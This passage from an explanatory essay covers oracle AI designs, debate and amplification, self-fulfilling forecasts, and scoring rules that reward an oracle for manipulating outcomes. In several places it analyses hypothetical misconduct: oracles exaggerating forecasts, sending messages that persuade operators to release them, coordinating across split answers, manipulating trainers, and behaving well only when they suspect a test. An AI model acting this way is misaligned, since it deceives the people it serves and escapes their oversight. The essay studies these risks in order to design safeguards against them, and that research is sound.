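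One of his readers suggested considering only programs below some fixed length and running time. The total error over all predictions then has a known limit, which depends on the length of the best program. Another reader answered that a limit on total error doesn't determine when the errors happen. If the limit allows a thousand mistakes over a lifetime of predictions, one of them could come when somebody asks how to build a more powerful AI.

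A reviewer of Xu's essay thought the danger extended well beyond Solomonoff's ideal, to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such an AI might conclude that it is probably in a simulation and try to please whoever runs it. A commenter objected that people don't reason this way. No argument about other universes would persuade him to stab a member of his family, because he gives more weight to what is in front of him than to a chain of abstractions. It is unclear whether a trained system would reason like the AI the reviewer describes or like the commenter, and the argument so far has no experimental support.

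### What reflection cannot supply

Even a perfect model of a person would be only as good as the person's judgment. Christiano gave the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would be no better than a first reaction. A much wiser being might think the same of an adult's considered judgment.

He replied that adults may have passed a threshold. They know to ask J "How should I approach this question?" and can absorb the answer in a few days. With J's help, an adult would probably play perfect chess, while a four-year-old would still play terribly. He thought that even without such a threshold, people's considered judgment would be much wiser than their ordinary judgment.

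Chess is a favourable example, though, because every line of play ends in a position that an adult can judge by looking, and the rest follows by a fixed rule. Questions about political economy don't divide into smaller questions with such clear answers.

Another objection is that a persuasive answer could spread from one question to others. Suppose some text V is so persuasive that anyone who receives it from J answers their own question with V. Then a function J that always returned V would satisfy J = R[J]. Christiano thought this extreme case was unlikely, because people answer some questions without asking J, and they wouldn't answer those with V. But he took seriously milder versions, in which misleading answers affect one another across a network of related questions.

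Christiano's remedy was to check everything. Before reading an answer, the person can ask J whether reading it would lead them into a mistake. They can also ask the same question in several ways. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. This doesn't help if all three share the same mistake, as they might if one piece of bad reasoning influenced them all. Christiano compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if each correction removes more errors than it introduces. If no amount of checking was enough, he would allow only questions that can't lead back to themselves, as in chess without repeated positions.

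Reflection also can't produce facts that nobody has observed. A person with J's help can't say exactly how much Mars weighs without measurements. Christiano didn't regard this as a serious drawback, because he was mainly thinking of the question "What should the machine do?", and the right answer can be "an experiment". That answer is useful for a machine that acts, but the limitation matters for an oracle, because someone who asks whether a weld will crack wants to know before building the plant.

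Cohen once considered bringing outside facts into the definition of a good answer. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he described an operator in a sealed room who reads the AI's answer and then has to make a randomly chosen prediction, such as whether a chemical will suppress the activity of a gene. The AI's reward depends on whether a later test in the outside world shows the prediction was right, so a good answer is one that helps a person predict correctly. Cohen saw that a crude scoring rule would reward the AI for telling the operator to predict failure every time, since most things don't work.

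### Amplification and debate

Some later proposals stay close to the 2012 version. *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, gives a mathematical form to one of them, the "question-answer counterfactual interval" (QACI). A real person receives a question and later returns an answer. The AI's goal refers to the answer this person would have given to a different question. The plan refers to a real event instead of defining a brain, but it still needs an exact way to find that event in a mathematical description of the universe.

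*Legitimate Deliberation*, a November 2025 essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, describes an AI that fully trusts whatever beliefs its trainers will give it later. If it expects them to want it shut down, it will shut down now. But if it can manipulate the trainers into approving of the manipulation, it will trust their approval too. Demski would train the AI to accept only conclusions that people reach legitimately, without tricks or coercion. He expects legitimacy to be as hard to define as human values, and wants people and AI systems to improve the definition together. One reader objected that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, so slightly different starting points could still lead to very different results.

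Other descendants replace the exact definition with real, trained systems. In *amplification*, which Christiano also proposed, a person answers questions with the help of an AI model. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers without the person, and the person uses the new model to answer harder questions. Each round replaces J with an approximation of R[J]. In the chess example, the first round would get finished games right, the second would add positions one move from the end, and so on. In practice, each round of training introduces errors, which later rounds may inherit.

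*Debate* needs far less of the person's time. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which of them was more truthful and useful. Suppose one claims that White wins from some chess position and the other denies it. They play the game out, each choosing moves for its own side. The judge only has to look at the final position of that one game, rather than examine the roughly 10⁵⁹ courses that a game of 40 turns could take with 30 possible moves at each turn.

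The three researchers proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who reads a single witness can settle only questions in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters had the full text and could quote from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. When the judges were weaker AI models, the figures were 76% and 48%. These debaters had an advantage because they had read the story, and a debater that is much more intelligent than the judge might be harder to supervise.

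The 2018 theorem also assumes that an honest debater can find any flaw in the other side's case. A dishonest debater could split a false claim into 100 plausible steps without either side knowing which step is wrong, so the honest debater could not show where the argument fails.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks a probability to dispute, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and no longer has to locate the flaw.

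They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small errors in the probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. An argument of 100 independent steps that must all be right doesn't meet this condition, because if the estimator gives each step a 99% chance instead of certainty, the chance that the whole argument is right falls to about 37%.

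## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts, because people read it and react. If an oracle forecasts heavy traffic on one road, drivers may take another. Even an oracle that only answers questions therefore influences some of the events it predicts. This doesn't happen with a question such as whether White can win from some chess position, because announcing the answer doesn't change it.

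### A forecast of a company's profit

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, invented 26 companies to study this problem. If nobody reads a forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the oracle publishes a forecast, investors and customers react to it, and the company's profit becomes

0.7c + 0.6p

where c is the profit without a published forecast and p is the forecast.

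For the company with c = 6, a forecast of 6 would be exactly right if the oracle kept it secret, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If the oracle publishes 7.8 instead, the profit rises to 8.88. The published forecast is right only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. This is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because somebody announced it. Mathematically it is a fixed point, like the considered judgment of Christiano's imagined person.

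Both 6 and 10.5 are reasonable answers, depending on whether the person asking wants to know how strong the company is without the publicity (6) or what its accounts will show (10.5).

A forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will approach 10.5, publishing 6, then 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of repeated retraining. It calls predictions *performative* if they influence their own outcomes, and a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own predictions bring about, so that retraining it on those data changes nothing. The paper proves necessary and sufficient conditions for retraining to reach a stable model whose errors are nearly as small as possible.

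In the example, retraining works because raising the forecast by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6. If it raised the profit by 1.2, each correction would be bigger than the last and the forecasts would grow without limit. One remedy is to slow the retraining so that the model can't change too much at once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews this and similar methods.

Stability doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a toy example in which methods for finding stable models converge on the one with the highest expected loss. An excellent record also doesn't show that a forecaster merely described events. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain "computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes". An oracle that published 10.5 would have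 a perfect record, although its forecast would have caused 4.5 of the profit.

### Three forecasts of a bank run

The company has only one self-confirming prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, described a case with three. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability of a run then becomes

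p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The forecast is correct when the product is zero, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. With repeated retraining, the first forecast determines which of these values the newspaper ends up with. A forecast of 50% produces a real probability of 47.6%, and later forecasts fall towards 10%. A forecast of 70% produces 71.8%, and later forecasts rise towards 90%. The newspaper ends up at 60% only if its first forecast is exactly 60%.

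If the oracle knows how readers will react, it can choose which forecast to give. Depositors would prefer 10%, but accuracy alone gives no reason to choose it over 90%. The quadratic rule, a standard way to score forecasts, gives both an expected score of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for 60%.

However, neither 10% nor 90% gets the highest expected score. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the real probability becomes 94.6%. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of certainty scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so its expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892, and no other forecast does better. An oracle that maximised this score would exaggerate the danger, which would make the run almost certain.

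People who read a forecast of disaster often try to prevent it, so predictions of many disasters could not be self-confirming. Bank runs are an exception because each depositor who reads such a forecast is safer withdrawing, although all of them would be better off if nobody withdrew.

### Why exaggeration can pay

The quadratic rule is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that reporting one's true expectation earns the most, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A version for yes-or-no questions shows why the condition matters. The forecaster pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the real probability is q, the expected penalty is

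(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50%. If the forecast can't change q, the forecaster can reduce only the first part, so the best report is p = q. If the forecast does change q, the forecaster can also reduce the second part by making the event more predictable.

Suppose the oracle is asked whether one of the companies will survive the year, and a prediction of p makes the real probability 0.49 + 0.3p. The self-confirming prediction is 70%, with an expected penalty of 0.21. If the oracle instead predicts 85%, the real probability is 74.5%. The error adds 0.011 to the penalty, but the part due to unpredictability falls from 0.21 to 0.190, so the total is 0.201, lower than for the accurate prediction.

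The penalty for a small exaggeration is only the square of the error, while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to the exaggeration, so some exaggeration nearly always gives a net gain. Exceptions include a self-confirming prediction of exactly 50%, where a small change in q barely affects how predictable the event is.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this defect. Under such a rule, only the true expectation scores highest on average, yet there are cases where the only self-confirming prediction isn't the best-scoring one. They also showed that if the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a wide range of smooth possibilities, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is self-confirming is zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

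They estimated the size of the error by simulating questions with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly chosen linear relations between forecast and outcome. The best-scoring forecasts were off by 0.10 on average, measured as a distance between lists of probabilities. That is about the same error as wrongly shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Real audiences may not react to forecasts like random linear functions.

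For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome can in principle construct a proper scoring rule that makes the best report as close to the real probability as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compared this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

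Even with the yes-or-no remedy, the oracle would favour some self-confirming predictions over others. In the bank example, it would favour one of the extremes, 10% or 90%, depending on the details of the rule.

The choice of rule can matter even more when the answer is a number. For the company with c = 6, two rules could score a forecast p when the profit turns out to be F: −(F − p)² and 2pF − p². They differ only by F², which a secret forecast can't change, so they reward the same secret forecasts. If the forecast is public, the first rule gives its highest score to 10.5, where the error is zero. Under the second, publishing 10.5 scores 110.25, but publishing 20 produces a profit of 16.2 and scores 248. The score keeps rising with the forecast, so the oracle would publish the largest number it could.

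Chan had earlier found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem within that model.

### Forecasts for each possible response

Some questions have no self-confirming prediction. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of a large Covid outbreak, and distancing always prevents one. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of 50% or less lets it happen, so no probability the forecaster announces can be correct.

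Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij used this example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) to argue for forecasts that are conditional on the response. The forecaster says there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it. Both statements are correct whatever the officials do. Similarly, climate scientists make separate temperature forecasts for several levels of pollution.

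This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names. But it gives the oracle a new reason to mislead people. Suppose an investor will fund whichever of two companies, A or B, seems more likely to succeed. A's true chance of success is 50% and B's is 25%. If the oracle reports both honestly, the investor funds A, and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.25. If it reports B's chance honestly but claims that A's is only 20%, the investor funds B. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, and the oracle's expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

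Othman and Sandholm, who devised the original version of this example in 2010, proved that if the investor always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem with a single forecaster. Hudson showed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that two competing forecasters can solve it. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, and the investor believes the more favourable forecast for each company.

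Suppose both oracles claim that A has a 20% chance. Either can gain by switching to the truth. The investor then funds A, and the honest oracle's expected penalty is 0.25 while the other's is 0.34, so the honest one wins by 0.09. Steering the investor towards B wouldn't help either oracle, because an easier question improves both scores equally. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where neither oracle can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the investor makes the best choice and both oracles tell the truth about it. In toy experiments, training on such a competition could also remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

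The main proof assumes that the oracles know the real probabilities and that each takes the other's forecasts as given. If two copies of one model could coordinate perfectly, their scores would still add up to zero, so they would have nothing to gain from either manipulation or honesty. The method also needs a decision-maker with a list of options, which doesn't describe the thousands of investors who might react to a published profit forecast.

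Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules fail in general even for forecasts that depend on the response. They proposed penalizing the oracle only for its error, after subtracting an estimate of how unpredictable the event was. In the example of the company that may not survive the year, this would make 70% the best answer again. But the estimate requires repeated cases, with at least two outcomes for each response that occurs. Somebody could collect these for a hundred similar companies, but not for a particular election, because it happens only once.

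### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke kept the ordinary scoring rule and changed when it applies. To be deliberately pessimistic, they also assumed that the oracle is an agent that would earn the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one message would lead its readers to release it. If the oracle were rewarded for answers that people read, it would send that message.

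Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit. It doesn't know whether anyone will read the answer.
2. A random draw usually decides that people will. The operators then give the oracle a reward of 0 and shut it down before they read anything.
3. Occasionally the draw decides that nobody will ever read the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until F is known, and gives the oracle the score S(F, o) from a proper scoring rule.

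Let E be the event that the answer goes unread, and let I_E be 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

I_E × S(F, o)

Writing 𝔼 for an average over everything that might happen, the expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by 𝔼[S(F, o) | E], the average score in the cases where E happens. The oracle can't change the probability of E, so it has to maximise the average score. If the rule is −(F − o)², that average equals

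−(𝔼(F | E) − o)² − (the variance of F, given E)

The variance measures how unpredictable F is. Only cases where nobody reads o count, so o can't affect the variance or the average value of F. The best answer is therefore o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

For the company with c = 6, this is 6. If the oracle answered 10.5, it would receive a penalty of 20.25 when the answer went unread and gain nothing when people read it. A message that persuaded people to release the oracle would not help it either, because an unread message can't persuade anyone, and by the time people read one, the oracle has already received its reward of 0.

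Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the arithmetic by training a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 artificial neurons. The input was a list of 26 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marked the company, and the output was a forecast of that company's profit. The network learned only from episodes in which nobody read the answer. Its average squared error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in the episodes where people read the answer, because publishing the forecast had changed the profits.

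The remaining error follows from the formula. Once the network has learned to answer c, publishing that forecast leads to a profit of 1.3c, so the forecast is wrong by 0.3c. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error is about 19. The experiment confirms that the reward teaches the intended answer, but it doesn't test safety, because a network this small couldn't have tried to manipulate anyone.

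An answer that ignores its own effects can still be useful. The forecasts rank the 26 companies correctly, and a user who knows how investors react can work out the 7.8 from the 6. When the answer is a warning, people may want to know what would happen if nobody read it. Health officials, for example, need a forecast of how many people will fall ill if nobody acts on a warning, and they hope the actual number will be lower.

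The design has practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, 1,000 lessons take about 100,000 questions, and the operators must do without the answers to those 1,000. An automatic system must also be able to determine the right answer without anyone's help. To settle whether a treatment works, somebody has to test it even when nobody has read the oracle's answer.

That automatic system must also resist manipulation, since it receives the answers that earn rewards. The random draw must resist it too, because under the rule −(F − o)², an answer that people read earns 0 and an unread one usually earns less. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore have an incentive to make sure people always read its answers. The argument also does not rule out the oracle producing a harmful message by accident, since it shows only that the oracle has no incentive to send one.

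### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what the answer can be. A *low-bandwidth oracle* must pick from a short list that people have fixed and checked for anything dangerous in advance. If the question is which of 26 companies will perform best on the stock market next week, the list might contain the companies' names.

After the week is over, the oracle's reward depends on the rank r of the company it named:

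(26 − r) / 25

The oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.88 for the fourth best and 0 for the worst. It must maximize only its reward for this question. If it also tried to maximize later rewards, it might give a series of answers that were harmless individually but dangerous together.

People act on the answer before the outcome is known, so the problem of self-confirming predictions returns. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommended questions that are *top answer preserving*. A question has this property if the best answer when the oracle says nothing is still the best when people hear the oracle's answer.

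Suppose, for simplicity, that the oracle is asked which company will make the largest profit, and that being named adds a fixed amount to a company's profit. The strongest two would otherwise make 25 and 24. If being named adds 0.5, the oracle can't lift the second company above the first, so its best answer is still the strongest company. If it adds 5, any of the five strongest companies would come first if the oracle named it. All five answers would then earn the full reward, so the question would no longer have a single right answer. If it adds 30, the oracle could choose any company on the list.

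Combining several oracles creates another danger. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, because they have checked all 32 possibilities. They have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is harmless on its own, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If one combination would persuade people to release both oracles, each oracle has a reason to supply its half.

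The problem gets worse with each additional answer, even though a dangerous message of 10 bits may be hard to imagine. If the 26 companies were called A to Z, a hundred answers in a row could spell out an argument, although no single answer could persuade anybody of anything.

The remedy is for people to check the first oracle's half of the answer, give the reward and shut that oracle down before starting the second one. This isn't possible if the first half can't be checked until the second half arrives.

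In the dialogue about the sealed oracle on the Moon, Bob argued that even one bit could do harm if the AI had goals beyond answering. Rewarding each question separately is meant to prevent such goals, but whether the trained system lacks them depends on its training.

### What the training leaves open

The counterfactual oracle works as intended only if nobody learns the answer in the cases used for scoring, but the operators have a strong reason to break this rule because they want to know the answer. If the draw hides it, they may ask again in different words and publish the second answer, p. The company's profit is then 4.2 + 0.6p, and the automatic system uses this profit to score the first answer. If the same oracle produces both answers, training pushes its answers towards 10.5, the prediction the design was supposed to avoid.

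Two firms that each have an oracle could cause the same problem without breaking any rule. Suppose each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. The first oracle's best answer is then 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second's, and the second's is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the first's. Both conditions hold only if each oracle answers 10.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke saw part of this problem, and warned operators not to put a question to a second oracle if the first oracle's answer went unread. People want to know what would happen if neither answer were read. If two firms each independently hide one answer in a hundred, both answers will be hidden only once in 10,000 questions. A shared random draw would keep the rate at one in a hundred, but competing firms would have to agree to it and ask their questions at the same time.

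One might instead ask the oracle to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, and might build another oracle to get one. A world where nobody could build any oracle avoids this problem, but it might differ so much from ours that forecasts about it would be of little use. It is also unclear how to train a system on a world that never occurs. A compromise is to ask what would happen if people read a simple forecast, such as last year's profit, instead of the oracle's. This prevents a search for self-confirming predictions, although somebody has to choose the simple forecast.

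Hiding answers is also expensive compared with training on historical records, which already contain millions of outcomes. The trouble is that no forecast by the new oracle affected any of them. Several quite different kinds of oracle would therefore do equally well in training and differ only afterwards. For the company with c = 6:

| What the oracle has learned to do | Its answer about past data | Its answer when people will read it |
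|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens if its answer goes unread | 6 | 6 |
| Give a forecast that will be accurate once published | 6 | 10.5 |
| Get the highest score under the rule 2pF − p² | 6 | The largest number allowed |

There is some reason to expect training to produce an oracle that doesn't try to influence events. Every accurate forecaster has to estimate what will happen, but one that maximises its score must also work out how each possible report would change the outcome. This extra work never improves the score on past data, so training on that data doesn't reward it.

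Hudson listed several ways an oracle might learn it anyway. A model might search through possible reports for the one with the highest expected score, and keep doing so once its reports had effects. Competition between companies could also favour such models, even if training didn't. An oracle that publishes 10.5 is exactly right, while one that publishes 6 misses by 1.8. Customers who compare the two records will probably choose the first, without knowing why it is more accurate.

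Past data also can't show whether an oracle maximizes accuracy on one question or across many. An oracle that maximizes accuracy over its whole lifetime might give a poor answer today to get easier questions later. During training, its answers don't affect which questions come next, so it would behave like an oracle that treats each question separately. Even an oracle that maximizes accuracy on only one question might predict that its copies will reason as it does, and so choose answers that help them all.

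### AI forecasters in 2026

Until recently, AI forecasts weren't good enough for many people to act on. In 2026, AI systems matched the best human forecasters on standard questions about politics, business and other current events.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, on the institute's own test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). That month, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions open to people and machines. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that an AI led the contest on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had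 written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By September an AI had won the cup, the first to do so in any season, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

A single contest involves a lot of luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. Individual results were a little better for people, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

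These contests come close to measuring how accurate forecasts are when nobody reads them. One question in the spring series was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and a contest entry is unlikely to have changed how many people bought a car. A good record on such questions is evidence that a system can predict events its forecasts don't affect. It is much weaker evidence of how accurate the system's forecasts would be if all of Tesla's investors read them.

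More people may soon read AI forecasts, because they have become cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI system whether a new project would halve the rate of respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A second company's system gave 8.8%. The case of two firms that each have an oracle is therefore no longer hypothetical, although the similar answers don't show that either forecast took the other into account.

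Alexander also asked both systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. His movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. If the treaty's supporters had believed the forecasts and given up, the treaty would have become less likely, making the forecasts partly self-fulfilling. Alexander remained hopeful because he suspected that the question was too unusual for the systems to answer well.

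Trading gives AI forecasts a more direct effect. Alexander met a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The founder couldn't repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. These bets move the market's prices but don't necessarily change the events people are betting on. When the forecast is of a share price, however, trading on it moves the price being forecast.

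The same post quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, better analysis will soon stop improving forecasting scores. A system under pressure to score higher could then do little except make events more predictable, which is the incentive Oesterheld and colleagues described.

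Forecasts conditional on the response would help with this, but they are hard to test because people observe the result of only one response. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He put conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges, such as forecasting how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

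## Choosing which questions to ask

Even if an oracle never makes a mistake, someone has to choose its questions, and an unwise choice can do a great deal of harm. A correct answer to "What is the cheapest way to start a pandemic?" is more dangerous than a wrong one, and a government could use a perfect election forecast to decide which voters to intimidate.

### Predictions and plans

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom sorted questions into predictions ("what would happen if") and problems ("how can we achieve"). A city that asks what would happen to traffic if it closed a bridge has already chosen the action, and the oracle only describes the consequences. If the city asks how to cut traffic by a third, the oracle chooses the action. Its plan may meet the target in a way the city forgot to forbid, such as making petrol unaffordable.

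Asking for predictions can amount to asking for a solution, since a city could ask for predictions about 1,000 plans and adopt the one with the best forecast. This is still safer than asking for a plan, because people wrote all 1,000 and presumably understand them. But the forecasts have to describe what the city cares about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a predictor that forecasts only what cameras will show. It would make the same forecast whether a diamond stays in its vault or a thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Someone who always chose the action whose predicted footage showed the happiest people might end up with people who only look happy.

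Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred questions with specific, checkable and reversible answers. They would rather ask for a better bulldozer than for a new world economy. When a request is specific, the oracle has to infer less about what people want. Engineers can build the bulldozer, test it, and scrap it if it fails. Nobody could say exactly what a new world economy should achieve or test one on a small scale, and the old economy might be gone by the time the new one's faults appeared.

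They also suggested publishing the list of questions in advance and requiring a nine-tenths vote. Publication gives outsiders time to notice when a question would mainly benefit whoever controls the machine. Under a nine-tenths rule, two members of a committee of ten can block a question that the other eight support, even one that would have saved lives.

### What the criteria exclude

Some excluded questions are among the most valuable. Doctors can't take back a vaccine after a billion people have received it, and no reasonable trial would detect a side effect that takes thirty years to appear. The question of how governments should respond to a superintelligent AI fails on all three counts.

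The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Armstrong worked, asked for suggestions in an open call, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*. One reader replied that an AI that doesn't destroy the world doesn't automatically save it, and asked why questions that "only save a few million lives" would matter if somebody else may soon build a dangerous AI. This is close to Bob's standard in the dialogue about the provability oracle, but saving a few million lives is worth doing even if a larger danger remains.

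One might hope to start with questions about bulldozers and move on to questions about economies once the oracle has a good record. Another reader suggested mixing in questions whose answers people already know, so that the oracle can't tell which are tests. That works best for routine questions. An oracle that behaved well only when it thought it might be facing a test could recognise that a request for help with an unprecedented crisis was real.

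The criteria also allow some terrible questions. A recipe for a nerve agent is specific, and a chemist can check it on a small sample. Destroying the sample reverses the experiment, but the chemist will still know the recipe. Requiring answers to be specific, checkable and reversible protects people from the oracle's mistakes, but only publication and the vote protect them from other people who would misuse its answers.

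A reader of the open call doubted that anyone could judge a question in isolation. The danger also depends on the oracle's design and goal, what information it has, how people confine it and what they do with the answer. Careful wording cannot make up for a bad design. When someone proposed adding "consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy" to every question, another reader replied that a machine could use that energy to create a second machine to do the rest of the work.

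### Who may ask

In 2005, Michael Wilson raised the problem of plans in remarks that Bostrom quoted and answered on the SL4 mailing list. Wilson argued that asking an oracle for a plan of action lets it reshape the world "by using you as intermediary". The plan will be good only if the oracle understands what the person intends, which is also the main difficulty with an AI that acts on its own. He thought the oracle's designers had slightly reduced this problem without trying to solve it.

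Wilson called it "hopelessly naive" to make an oracle available to the public, or even to experts, because some fool would soon ask it how to build an AI that served the fool's personal goals. But he thought cautious and moral researchers could reduce the overall risk by building an oracle and using it in secret.

Bostrom agreed that the people who could question an oracle would be very powerful, and that it might be hard to put the right people in charge, but argued that it is equally hard to make sure the best people build the first powerful AI of any other kind. He therefore wanted to ask which kind of AI a given owner should build, whether that owner is the Pentagon, the United Nations or a research institute. A wise owner could use an oracle to make later steps safer, while an unwise one might ask it dangerous questions but would presumably have built a dangerous world-changing AI otherwise.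 Bostrom also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI.

His reply works for a group that could have built either machine. It doesn't answer Wilson's point about public access, because most potential users of a public oracle could never have built an AI. Bostrom's example was a terrorist who asks for the best way to destroy the world. The comparison also assumes that one group controls the first such machine. In 2026, however, Scott Alexander could buy similar forecasts from two competing companies, and a nine-tenths vote at one doesn't bind the other.

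### The 2019 contest

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. Entrants had to write them for one of the two designs he had described with O'Rourke. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list.

Each question also needed a way to score the answer by a fixed date, which disqualified many natural questions. Several people wanted to ask the oracle which questions they should ask it, since it would have the best information about what it could answer. Armstrong pointed out that a low-bandwidth oracle would need a list of questions to choose from. For a counterfactual oracle, he asked how anyone would reward a list of questions that nobody had seen.

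His own example is a donor who must choose among a million research projects on AI safety. The low-bandwidth oracle names project A, and the donor picks project B at random. The oracle earns its reward if the donor judges, a year later, that A did better than B. Nobody has to define good research in advance, because the oracle is predicting a later human judgment.

The best project would almost always beat a randomly chosen rival, but even the thousandth best would win about 99.9% of the time. An oracle that works out how to maximise its reward will name the best project. A system that only learns from wins and losses would need thousands of year-long trials to tell the best from the thousandth best.

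The donor asks the counterfactual oracle which project would most consistently beat the others, and promises to fund two random projects if the answer goes unread. Those two would include the oracle's choice only about twice in every million unread answers, so the donor would hardly ever learn whether the choice was good.

In the low-bandwidth version, the donor also knows which project the oracle recommended, and may judge that project more favourably. One entrant avoided this problem in a similar scheme for choosing experiments. The oracle ranks a million experiments and gives the ranking to a simple program, which picks three at random. People carry out those three without knowing where the oracle ranked them, and independent experts then rank them by usefulness. The oracle scores only if its ranking of the three agrees with the experts'. Afterwards the program reveals the oracle's ten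 highest-ranked experiments.

### The prizes

In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong (June 2020) gave the computer engineer Wei Dai the $350 prize for counterfactual questions, for any one of several entries. Armstrong thought the best suggestions in this category used the oracle to find out what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

Wei Dai also shared the $350 low-bandwidth prize with a user called William_S. In William_S's entry, people write a plan for building a safe AI and a list of lines of criticism. The oracle picks one line, and a random draw picks another. People spend a fixed period thinking about both, and the oracle earns its reward if its pick is more useful. Because people wrote the whole list, the oracle can't add a persuasive argument to its answer, but it also can't point out a flaw that nobody thought to include.

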